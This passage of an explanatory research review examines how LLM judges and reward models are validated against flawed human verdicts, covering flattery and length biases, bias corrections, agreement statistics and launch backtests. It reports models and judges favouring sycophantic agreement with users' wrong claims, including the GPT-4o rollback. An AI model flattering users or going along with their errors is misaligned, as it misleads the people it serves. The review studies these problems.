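| Arena | Visitors, about their own questions | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

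Arena's visitors had a personal stake in the answers, and they favoured agreement most strongly in the moral cases where it was least deserved. Their margin in favour of agreement also rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes cases to 16.3 in high-stakes ones. Among the crowdworkers, who were only playing the role of the user, the margin fell from 12.5 to 2.9. These results are consistent with people wanting reassurance mostly about their own problems.

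But the crowdworkers had the largest margin overall, which the explanation does not predict. The datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, and any of these differences could explain the pattern. Much of the overall preference for agreement was sensible, since users are often right. On valid factual claims, the margin was about 14 points both on Arena and among the crowdworkers.

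Researchers could test this explanation directly by collecting people's opinions, generating a plain and a flattering reply to each, and having every participant judge some replies to their own opinions and some to other people's. If the explanation is right, participants should choose the flattering reply more often when it is addressed to them.

How much effort raters make may also matter. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked raters to explain each choice in writing and warned that they would reject careless work. Someone who has to justify a choice may discount a compliment that would have prompted a quick thumbs up in ordinary use.

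None of these explanations accounts for the LLM judges' preference. An LLM judge also reads answers addressed to someone else, and flattery can't improve its opinion of itself. The preference presumably comes from training. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that, in their reward models' training data, annotators preferred the structured answer in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer was structured. A reward model trained on such data can learn to treat structure as a sign of quality even where it isn't. It could learn to favour agreement with the user in the same way, but the researchers analysed only the reward models' training data, so the origin of the three LLM judges' preference remains unknown.

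### Length, engagement and bold text

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six judges with human votes on about 5,000 ordinary Arena questions and found a different pattern of disagreement about style. In its statistical model, a judge's choice depends partly on the same preference as the voters' and partly on features that the judge weighs differently. The researchers started with 47 possible features and merged those that overlapped. Only three of the resulting features showed a statistically significant difference for any judge, and all six judges differed from the voters on those three.

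| Feature | GPT-4.1's coefficient | Range across the six judges | Who gave it more credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.54 | −2.05 to −0.54 | Voters |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 | −1.27 to −0.32 | Voters |
| Bold text | +0.25 | +0.25 to +0.77 | Judges |

Suppose voters would split evenly between two answers, one of which is a standard deviation longer than the other. Ignoring ties, GPT-4.1's coefficient implies that it would choose the longer answer about 37% of the time. If one answer instead had a standard deviation more bold text, GPT-4.1 would choose that answer about 56% of the time.

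LLM judges can favour long answers, as they are reputed to, and still favour them less than Arena's voters do. The models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the padded version 60.1% of the time, but those pairs were different. The padded answers had been rewritten to add words without adding much content, while the longer of two ordinary answers often has more content.

The experimental Llama 4 Maverick wrote long, lively and heavily formatted answers. These results suggest a judge would have given it less credit than voters did for length and liveliness, but more for bold text.

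As with style control, these associations don't prove that length or bold text is the cause. The differences between judges and voters were not significant on technical questions, but dividing the data left fewer questions in each group, which made differences harder to detect. The evidence on cheerfulness is mixed. On a second dataset, human graders rewarded positive sentiment more than judges did by one measure, but related measures showed the opposite for some judges.

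LLM judges can also disagree with voters because they rarely call a tie. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 judge about 5,100 battles from Search Arena, where the competing models search the web before answering. Voters called 32% of these battles a tie, counting votes that both answers were bad. GPT-4.1 called a tie in only 4%, despite instructions to do so when the answers had the same sources and nearly identical information. When voters had picked a winner, GPT-4.1 agreed with them about 66% of the time and chose the other answer about 32% of the time (1,102 battles).

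The researchers also scored each answer by how many relevant facts, or "nuggets", it contained, using GPT-4.1 to extract the facts and check each answer for them. This method picked the answer voters had rejected in only 817 battles, but largely because it treated small differences in score as ties. When both methods' ties are left out, the fact score matched the voters' choice in about 70% of battles, compared with about 68% for the judge.

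A reversal doesn't mean either side was wrong. For example, one visitor typed only "Potatoes". One model wrote about their history and nutritional value, and the other about varieties and cooking. The first answer got the higher fact score, but the visitor preferred the second. A judge couldn't tell from the question which one the visitor wanted.

### Do corrections remove these biases?

Reward models still sometimes reward flattery, despite several years of work on their biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, each on questions where it had given its highest score to the right answer. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases. The figure was 31% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

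Developers of several newer reward models overcorrected for the preference for long answers. Researchers wrote a short correct answer, a long correct answer and an incorrect answer to school mathematics problems. An older reward model favoured long answers, as expected. The newer models, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, were more likely to rank the incorrect answer above the correct one when the correct one was long.

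Fein and colleagues tried a different correction that requires no retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activations for long and short answers, found the direction in which the two groups differed, and removed the component along that direction before the model calculated its score. This reduced the bias for length, and similar corrections reduced the biases for an answer's position and for confident wording. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one percentage point.

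The method did not work well on sycophancy. When the correction made a model less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestions, it also made the model less likely to follow right ones, or had other drawbacks. Users are often right, so a correction has to distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement, which usually requires knowing the answer.

Retraining had a similar problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was always marked as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the biggest improvements for vagueness and jargon, but their disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. They had already chosen flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and the training widened that gap. The researchers did not retrain the three LLM judges, which preferred flattery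 much more strongly.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with the leading Skywork reward model and subtracted points for long answers.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |
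| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes. A plausible reason is that the model shortened its answers by dropping hedges, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a team that relied on that test would have missed these problems.

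Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, but it could in others. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a dispute. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post. A judge told to prefer brevity might therefore favour those answers more often.

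Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a correction succeeded or moved the bias elsewhere, because the new bias may appear only in answers the model writes after training. A backtest also uses a fixed set of old answers, so a corrected judge could pass it and still be a harmful source of reward. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported the evidence needed to rule this out. They recommend training a model with the corrected reward, or at least using it to select among many new answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together.

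### What happens when a biased judge matches a biased verdict?

An LLM judge from early 2025 would probably have leaned towards the April GPT-4o update, as OpenAI's test users did, because its answers were more flattering. The judge and the users could then have agreed because of a shared weakness for flattery. This is only a prediction, since none of these studies ran a judge on the unreleased answers from OpenAI's A/B test. The March version was sycophantic too, so the two versions' answers may have differed much less in flattery than Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs.

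Adjusting a judge to match past verdicts could make it favor flattery more. Cao and colleagues used reference labels to recalculate how much each attribute should count, without changing each judge's comparisons of individual attributes. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on pairs not used in the recalculation. This is useful when the labels are good, but if they came from users who rewarded flattery, the same method could give more weight to whatever made the flattering answers win.

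When such a judge supplies the reward in training, its preferences can affect the model more as training continues. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by varying judges' written instructions. They picked 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each without telling it that the study was about sycophancy. For each value, the researchers trained one small Llama model with a judge that rewarded the value and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite.

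After 10 training steps, models rewarded for the values went along with users inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than their counterparts. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 3.0 points (39.9% versus 36.9%), and all 20 pairs differed in the same direction. A model trained with neutral instructions had a rate of 37.9%.

The effect is modest, and the researchers chose the values to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The researchers also trained only one small model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a commercial chatbot.

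The cause was easy to find in some of the instructions. The judge for social harmony had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and the judge for supportiveness had to penalise answers that challenged the user's position. A team could catch wording like that by reading the instructions before training. A preference that the judge had learned in its own training would be harder to catch, because it would not appear in the instructions.

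## What does agreement with flawed verdicts show about a judge?

Agreement with flawed verdicts shows little about a judge unless we also know how many of the verdicts are wrong and whether the judge makes the same mistakes as the people who gave them. If 80% of the recorded verdicts are right, a judge with an 80% agreement rate could be perfect or could be right only 60% of the time. Teams often stop at the agreement rate anyway. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLJ Cards* that people typically validate a judge by correlating its scores with a reference they have chosen, which covers only one aspect of validity.

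### If the judge's mistakes are independent

Suppose every comparison has one better answer, by whatever standard the team cares about. The judge picks it with probability a, and the recorded verdict names it with probability q, the label accuracy. With only two answers to choose from, the judge and the record agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the judge is equally likely to be right whether or not the record is, the agreement rate is

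A = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

Suppose q, the share of records that are correct, is 80%. A perfect judge agrees with only the correct records, so it scores 80%. A judge that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, because it and the record are both right in 72% of comparisons and both wrong in another 2%. A coin flip scores 50% regardless of how many records are correct.

Treating the 74% as the judge's accuracy would understate that accuracy by 16 points. Medical researchers have the same problem with new diagnostic tests. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* warns that a new test can look less accurate than it is if researchers ignore errors in the "gold standard" they compare it with.

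Solving the formula for a gives the judge's accuracy:

a = (A + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

With A at 74% and q at 80%, this is 0.54 / 0.60, or 90%. The division magnifies any error in the agreement rate, especially when the records are less accurate. With 1,000 comparisons, the agreement rate has a margin of error of about 3 points. The resulting margin for the judge's estimated accuracy is 4.5 points if q is 80%, and 15 points if q is 60%. If q is 50%, the records contain no information about the judge.

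A wrong guess about q, the label accuracy, also distorts the estimate of the judge's accuracy. The same 74% agreement would imply that the judge is right 98% of the time if the labels were 75% accurate, but only 84% of the time if they were 85% accurate.

### If the judge makes the same mistakes as people

Independence is a doubtful assumption here, because LLM judges share some of people's liking for flattery and formatting. Without it, A and q only confine the judge's accuracy to a range:

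|A + q − 1| ≤ a ≤ 1 − |A − q|

To see why, let x be the share of comparisons in which the judge and the record are both right. Then the record alone is right in q − x, both are wrong in A − x, and the judge alone is right in the remaining 1 − A − q + x. Adding the share where both are right to the share where only the judge is right gives a = 2x + 1 − A − q. The upper limit follows because x cannot exceed either A or q, and the lower limit because no share can be negative.

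With 80% of the records right, the possibilities are as follows.

| Agreement rate | Judge's accuracy if mistakes are independent | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 40% | 80% |
| 74% | 90% | 54% | 94% |
| 80% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 90% | Impossible | 70% | 90% |
| 95% | Impossible | 75% | 85% |
| 100% | Impossible | 80% | 80% |

If 20 of 100 human verdicts are wrong, a judge that agrees with 80 of the 100 has at best accepted the 80 correct verdicts and rejected the 20 wrong ones. At worst, it has accepted all 20 wrong verdicts and rejected 20 correct ones.

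An agreement rate of 95% rules out an excellent judge, even though it looks better than a lower rate. Twenty of the 100 verdicts are wrong, and the judge disagreed with only five verdicts in total, so it accepted at least 15 wrong ones and its accuracy is at most 85%. A judge that agreed with every verdict would have repeated all 20 mistakes. High agreement also rules out a terrible judge, because it raises the lower limit on accuracy to 75%.

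A backtest can select the worse of two judges if that judge tends to be misled by the same answers as the voters, while the better judge's mistakes are independent of theirs.

| | Independent judge | Like-minded judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the record is right | 90% | 95% |
| Right when the record is wrong | 90% | 25% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 81% |
| Agreement with the records | 74% | 91% |

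The like-minded judge wins the backtest by 17 points and makes nearly twice as many mistakes.

The figures are invented, but researchers have found judges that are about as lopsided. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs check one another's comments on 366 faulty student programs. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would be right 91% of the time. Answering "valid" every time would do slightly better, at 92.5%. The judges were grading single comments, and the invalid ones they accepted were simply wrong, so the study does not show that judges share voters' mistakes. It does show that a judge can easily have high overall accuracy while rarely noticing a fault.

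### How many of the records are right?

The most direct way to estimate q is to have experts re-examine a random sample of the records without seeing the original verdict or the judge's choice. The experts need to apply the standard the team cares about, because asking them only which answer they like would just collect more preference votes.

Suppose experts check 200 records and find that the human verdict was right in 160. The label accuracy is then 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. If the judge agreed with the human verdict in 74% of all the records, the formula gives it an accuracy between 84% and 99%. Even that range assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the human verdicts.

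The team can do better by scoring the judge against the experts' answers on those 200 comparisons. This doesn't require assuming anything about how closely the judge's mistakes resemble those in the original human verdicts. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, the margin of error would be about 4 points. The team can also measure the judge's accuracy on the 40 wrong records, but with so few, the margin can reach 15 points.

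For past A/B tests, the published counts allow a cruder estimate of label accuracy. Of Dooskin's recorded winners, 44% lacked statistical significance. If half of those were right, and all the others were right, the label accuracy would be 78%. Winners without significance are right somewhat more than half the time, but a few of the significant ones will be wrong.

### Why not recheck only the disagreements?

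A team would save expert time by rechecking only the comparisons in which the judge and the record disagree. It would credit the judge whenever the experts sided with the judge, and count every agreement between the judge and the record as correct. Researchers who study diagnostic tests call this practice discrepant analysis, and statisticians have criticised it harshly.

Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that discrepant analysis usually makes a laboratory test look better than it is. Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputed claims that some of its estimates were nearly free of bias, calling the method biased and unscientific. The US Food and Drug Administration gave a worked example of the method's problems in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007).

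Applying it to the two hypothetical judges shows what goes wrong, even if the experts never make a mistake.

| Per 1,000 comparisons | Independent judge | Like-minded judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements, all counted as right | 740 | 910 |
| Disagreements that experts recheck | 260 | 90 |
| Disagreements settled in the judge's favour | 180 | 50 |
| Reported accuracy | 92% | 96% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 81% |

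The error equals the share of comparisons in which the judge and the record are both wrong, because experts review only the disagreements. It is 2 points for the independent judge and 15 for the like-minded one, which now appears to be the better judge. A coin flip would get a reported accuracy of 60%. The error can grow if a second LLM settles the disagreements instead of experts, since it may make the same mistakes as the judge.

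The team can fix this by also rechecking a random sample of the agreements. The like-minded judge agrees with 910 records, 150 of which are wrong, so a sample of 100 agreements would include about 16 wrong records. The team can still check a larger fraction of the disagreements, as long as it weights the two groups by their real sizes when it calculates the judge's accuracy.

### Can several imperfect raters replace an expert?

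In some circumstances, label accuracy can be estimated from how often voters agree. If two voters judge the same pair, have the same accuracy q and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 68% would then imply a label accuracy of 80%.

With three raters, they need not be equally accurate. For any two of them with independent mistakes, the agreement formula becomes

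2A − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two raters' accuracies. Suppose the judge agrees with the recorded votes in 74% of comparisons and with a second panel of people in 66%, while the votes and the panel agree in 62%. The three values of 2A − 1 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the judge, 2a − 1 is the square root of 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, which is 0.8, so its accuracy is 90%. Nobody had to know the right answer to a single comparison.

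Hui and Walter introduced a more general method for diagnostic tests in 1980. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which applies it, lists three requirements for two tests used on two populations:

- The disease is more common in one population than in the other.
- Each test has the same error rates in both populations.
- Once an animal's true status is known, the result of one test gives no further information about the other.

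For an LLM judge, the two tests would be the judge and the recorded votes. The two populations could be casual conversations and programming questions, if the new model is better more often in one than in the other. In each population, the two verdicts can combine in four ways. The shares of these combinations add up to 100%, so only three are free to vary, which gives six numbers across the two populations. There are also six unknowns: how often the new model is better in each population, and two error rates for each rater. The unknowns can be calculated if both raters are assumed to do better than chance. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives the general rule that R tests need at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1) populations, which is two for two tests and one for three.

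The requirement of equal error rates is easy to violate. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* discusses planning a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, and warns that if the test works differently in vaccinated and unvaccinated animals, a single estimate will be too high for one group and too low for the other. Similarly, a judge may well be better at comparing programs than advice about a family quarrel.

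Shared mistakes are worse because they may not be detectable from the numbers. In the example with three raters, suppose a second LLM replaces the panel and is just as accurate, but is misled by some of the same answers as the judge. If this raises its agreement with the judge from 66% to 75%, the calculation puts the judge's accuracy at 100%. Even raters with different tastes can make correlated mistakes, because some comparisons are hard for everyone. Researchers have developed models that allow for such dependence, but *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* cautions that the estimates then depend on which model they choose.

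The method therefore works best with raters that have different weaknesses, such as voters, a specialist who checks facts and an automatic test of whether the code runs. Three language models trained on similar data are a poor choice.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

All of these calculations assume that each comparison has one better answer, but a prompt as vague as "Potatoes" can have several equally reasonable ones.

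In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when raters have to pick one option even though they find several reasonable. For example, raters might have to call each of two chatbot outputs toxic or not toxic, and those who find both labels reasonable might split evenly between them.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choose "toxic" if forced | Accept "toxic" as reasonable |
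|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Second output | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

A company that wants to remove anything most people could reasonably call toxic should remove the second output and keep the first. Raters' forced choices are identical for the two outputs, so agreement with those choices can't show whether a judge can tell the outputs apart. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can recover raters' fuller opinions from forced choices only if the instructions say what to choose whenever more than one option fits, for example by telling raters when to choose "maybe".

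They then tested how much this matters for selecting a judge, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. In the published version, the standard method selected judges that did up to 31% worse at the eventual task than judges selected with the fuller ratings. An earlier preprint, with eight LLMs, reported a figure of 30%. In the preprint's example, a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choices and Mistral Small ranked second to last, but Mistral Small was the best judge when measured by how often each model would make the same filtering decisions as people.

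The 31% is the worst case, and on one of the language tasks both methods selected the same judge. The human ratings were also partly simulated. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers varied the probability that someone who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. When that probability was below about 20 to 30%, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as theirs. That measure compares the distribution of people's ratings with the distribution of the judge's ratings over repeated runs, whereas a simple agreement rate uses only the most common rating. The researchers also assumed the same probability for every item in a task, although some outputs are surely more ambiguous than others.

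Fixing the problem takes fairly little work. A team can add a clearly defined "tie" option to new comparisons. For old ones, it can ask raters to give both a single choice and all reasonable choices on a small sample. In the experiments, 100 such items were almost as useful as complete data. These fixes don't help with flattery, because a rater who enjoys a flattering answer will also list it as reasonable.

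### Correcting a judge with a few good labels

A team that doesn't trust a judge can still use it to estimate a model's true failure rate if the team knows the judge's error rates. Suppose a judge marks 20% of a model's answers as failures, and a check has shown that it catches 80% of real failures but also flags 10% of good answers. The true failure rate is then (20 − 10) / (80 − 10), or about 14%.

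When the check is small, however, the error rates are uncertain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit how far the estimates can stray. The method combines a small set of answers labelled by both people and the judge with a much larger set labelled only by the judge. It finds the failure rate and the two error rates that make all these labels most probable, but considers only error rates within a range that the small set supports. If people found 40 failures in the small set and the judge caught 32 of them, the range for its catch rate would be roughly 71 to 86%.

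These are 75% ranges, so each has about a one-in-four chance of missing the true rate. Shen and colleagues accept some bias to get estimates that vary less from sample to sample. Their method's average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, which corresponds to a typical error up to about 5% smaller. A version with separate error rates for answers on which the judge was more or less confident had an average squared error up to about 30% lower than the strongest alternative, or a typical error up to about 16% smaller. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

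The method treats the human labels as the truth. If the small set contains ordinary votes, the method estimates how often voters would call an answer a failure, so it misses any failures they overlook. The method also assumes that both sets are random samples of the same model's answers, and that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets, or at least within each confidence group.

Jain and colleagues applied a similar correction across models. They used human labels for five models to estimate each judge's error rates, then predicted what share of another model's comments was valid. The largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for their best voting rule, which rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges did.

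This correction relies on a judge having similar error rates for every model it checks. That held well enough for comments on student programs, but it may not hold if a developer trains a model to please. A judge that catches most of a blunt model's bad advice may miss more of it when a new model adds praise to the same advice. The team would then need fresh expert labels for the new model, which it had hoped to avoid collecting.

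### Whole launch decisions

There are so few launch decisions that even a perfect record could be due to chance. Guessing by coin flip would get three out of three right one time in eight.

| Judge's record | How often a coin would do as well | 95% lower bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 time in 8 | 37% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 time in 32 | 55% |
| 9 of 10 | 1 time in 93 | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 1 time in 1,024 | 74% |
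| 20 of 20 | 1 time in a million | 86% |

The lower bound is the accuracy at which a judge would get all three decisions right only 5% of the time. That accuracy is about 37%, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Three correct decisions are therefore compatible with a judge that is usually wrong, and the bound rises above 50% only after five in a row. These figures also assume that someone knows the right answer for every launch.

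Running the judge on more answers from the same launch does not solve this. A thousand pairs from one A/B test can show precisely which model the judge prefers, but if the judge prefers the wrong model because of that model's tone, it will probably do so in every batch. The thousand pairs therefore count as one decision for predicting future launches.

The test also needs successful launches and rejected candidates, because a judge that always picks the old model would be right about every famous failure. The spring 2025 cases provide less evidence than three decisions would, because only the GPT-4o update was a launch that its developer reversed.

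A small set of launches also stops being a fair test once a team uses it to improve the judge. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the judge's instructions, all no better than a coin flip, and keeps whichever does best on three past launches. If the versions' choices were independent, there would be a 93% chance that at least one version got all three right. Versions of the same judge tend to choose alike, which lowers that chance, but a perfect record on the three launches would still be very weak evidence that the winner will get the next one right.

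## What should a judge reproduce when the recorded verdict was wrong?

What the judge should reproduce depends on what the team will use it for. A judge that forecasts how users will react should reproduce their votes, even if acting on those votes turned out to be a mistake. A judge that helps decide which model to launch needs at least two labels for each comparison, one for what users liked and one for whether the answers met a standard written beforehand. In both cases, the backtest should also include launches that turned out well.

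### The votes as cast

A company can A/B test only a few candidates at a time, and a good forecast of how users will react helps it choose which to test.

Two studies from Meta suggest that forecasting can work. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* ran a backtest on ten versions of Meta's chat model, none trained directly to earn "Love" reactions. The researchers scored each version's answers to 10,000 fixed prompts with their reward model, then compared the average scores with the changes in Love reactions in past A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is high.

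Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, tried to predict how much people would use an assistant over a week. They trained a classifier to estimate whether a user would return within six hours of a session. They then combined its scores in a formula with three other features known before the test, including whether one model belonged to a higher capability tier than the other. They froze the formula and applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later A/B tests. Of its 75 definite predictions, 58 were right, none had the wrong direction, and 17 were for comparisons where the A/B test found no clear difference.

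The classifier alone made 72 definite predictions, of which 24 were right and 31 were in the wrong direction. All 31 were for comparisons between models in different capability tiers. Within the same tier, the classifier did about as well as the full formula. Much of the formula's success therefore came from knowing the models' tiers, which doesn't require reading any answers.

General-purpose LLMs have done worse, though on different tasks. Dooskin's judge barely beat chance at predicting which web page would win. Schultzberg had GPT-4o mini rate how clearly headlines from the website Upworthy told readers what they would get, and the ratings explained about 2% of the differences in click effects. Because the judge rated clarity rather than clickability, this mostly shows that a precise measurement of one quality can be nearly useless for predicting another. In *Statistical Foundations of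 LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson (2026) used LLM outputs in place of human responses to Upworthy's headlines. The raw outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on people, but calibrating them against human data closed the gap.

| Backtest | What made the predictions | Past A/B tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* | Reward model trained on Love reactions | 10 versions of a chat model | Correlation of 0.95 |
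| Li and colleagues | Classifier trained on return visits, plus three other features | 113 comparisons from 8 tests | 58 of 75 predictions right |
| Dooskin | Gemini 3 Flash | 330 tests of web pages | Kappa of 0.14 |
| Schultzberg | GPT-4o mini | 183 tests of headlines | 2% of differences explained |
| Persson | Uncalibrated LLM outputs | Upworthy headline tests | 39% of the effect recovered |

The successful predictors learned from the same users whose behaviour they had to predict. Li and colleagues also compared their method with five other evaluators used in the same program, a mix of LLM judges and rule-based checks. On a shared set of 157 comparisons, their method had an F1 score of 72%, and the best of the others had 47%. F1 combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of real differences the method found. A team that wants forecasts should probably train on its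 users' reactions instead of asking a general judge which answer is better.

Some evidence is more favourable to judges. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports that development guided by LLM judges raised customer satisfaction in live use for five support agents. But improving on an older support system is easier than choosing between two similar versions of a new one, and five successes don't show how often the judge's preferred change would have performed worse.

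The main objection to using votes as a target is that all these backtests treat users' reactions as the right answer. A predictor that correctly forecast OpenAI's April result would have received a perfect score. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* acknowledges similar limits. Its reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The paper warns that the model would mainly reward a positive tone if used alone.

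Users also change their questions when the model changes. For example, a warmer model may attract more personal questions. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) argues that a comparison on fixed prompts therefore can't predict a live A/B test by itself. The paper suggests using earlier launches to estimate how much a new model changes the mix of prompts. If 5% of the prompts change, a candidate's share of votes can move by up to 5 percentage points, so a judge's narrow preference on old prompts may not hold in live use.

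### The revised verdict

A company that reverses a launch usually knows more than it did on launch day, so its revised verdict is the natural one to reproduce for a judge meant to prevent bad launches. But revised verdicts are few, often follow a public outcry, and may settle only a narrow question. For example, when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, it judged the March version better than the April one, but this did not show that the March version was good.

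Which judge scores higher can depend on whether the target is the original verdicts or the corrected ones. In an invented example, a company approved 20 launches and later overturned 3 of those approvals. One judge copies the original verdicts. A more cautious judge rejects the 3 bad launches, but also 2 of the 17 good ones.

| | Copying judge | Cautious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bad launches rejected | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
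| Good launches rejected | 0 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| Matches with the recorded verdicts | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Matches with the revised verdicts | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The copying judge scores clearly higher on the recorded verdicts, but the cautious judge scores slightly higher on the revised ones. That small lead is very weak evidence that the cautious judge is more accurate overall, because the two judges disagree on only five launches and the cautious one is right about three of them.

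The kinds of mistake the two judges make are more informative. The copying judge is better for forecasting which launches the company's test users will approve of. The cautious judge is far better for finding launches that deserve a closer look, because reviewers would examine five launches and find all three bad ones, whereas the copying judge would give them none to examine.

If the judge makes the launch decision by itself, the copying judge allows three bad launches and the cautious judge blocks two good ones. The cautious judge is therefore better if a bad launch does more than two-thirds as much harm as blocking a good one. That is likely for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, especially since the company can revise a rejected model and test it again. The copying judge might be better for a small change that the company can undo within minutes.

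The copying judge is risky as a source of training reward. Training reinforces answers that the judge rates highly, so the model may learn to produce more of whatever made the three bad launches popular. The cautious judge is safer in that respect, but the company should find out why it rejected two good launches before using it for training, since training would amplify that preference too.

The copying judge might not be reading the answers, because a rule that approves everything would get the same scores. Cohen's kappa against the revised verdicts is 0 for the copying judge and 0.69 for the cautious one. Scoring against the recorded verdicts could not show this difference because all 20 are approvals.

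### A written standard or expert opinion

A standard written before the launch avoids hindsight and gives a reason for each label. Reviewers can apply a rule against undeserved praise to a thousand separate answers, while a revised verdict on a launch provides only one label. But a standard covers only the problems its writers thought of, and experts can notice others, as OpenAI's testers did.

But experts can share mistaken beliefs. Dooskin took the two pages from each of 50 real A/B tests and asked 15 people with at least two years of A/B testing experience which page had won. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests. Yet they agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.53. A judge trained to match them would have learned their shared beliefs about web design, which did not predict the winners.

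These experts had to guess how other people would behave. Someone who checks whether a medical answer is accurate, or whether praise for a business plan is deserved, has an easier task and can look for evidence. A team should therefore ask experts about the quality of answers and learn from users what they like.

A judge with a sound standard can still rank two models wrongly if it applies the standard less accurately to one of them. Suppose 65% of the old model's answers meet the standard, but only 63% of the new model's do. The judge passes 90% of good answers from both. It wrongly passes 5% of the old model's bad answers, but 15% of the new model's, because praise makes their faults harder to spot. The judge then passes about 60% of the old model's answers and 62% of the new model's, so the worse model appears better.

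Schultzberg shows that such uneven accuracy can reverse a comparison. In his example, a judge is three percentage points less likely to recognise good answers from the new version than from the old one, which turns a real gain of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25. Testing more answers would not correct the error, but human labels on a sample from each version can reveal it.

### Each signal separately

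A single overall verdict can hide a conflict that decision-makers need to see, like the one between OpenAI's A/B results and its testers' assessments. A judge that scores appeal, honesty and accuracy separately could show such a conflict, even if its overall preference was wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* kept three such scores, for Love reactions, helpfulness and safety. Love generally rose with helpfulness but tended to conflict with safety. But when the researchers trained more aggressively for Love, the gain in Love reactions grew from 9.7% to 28%, and the loss in helpfulness from 4% to 16%. Someone who saw only the Love reactions would have chosen the aggressive version.

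Quality and benefit can also need separate tests. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a video service that used a judge to check short explanations of its recommendations. Its researchers considered high agreement between the judge and people necessary but not sufficient, since even good explanations might not help anyone. They ran a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members, comparing the explanations with none, and found two effects that the judge's scores could not have revealed. The share of viewing that went to unfamiliar titles rose by 0.2%, and sessions in which people found something to play rose by 0.3%.

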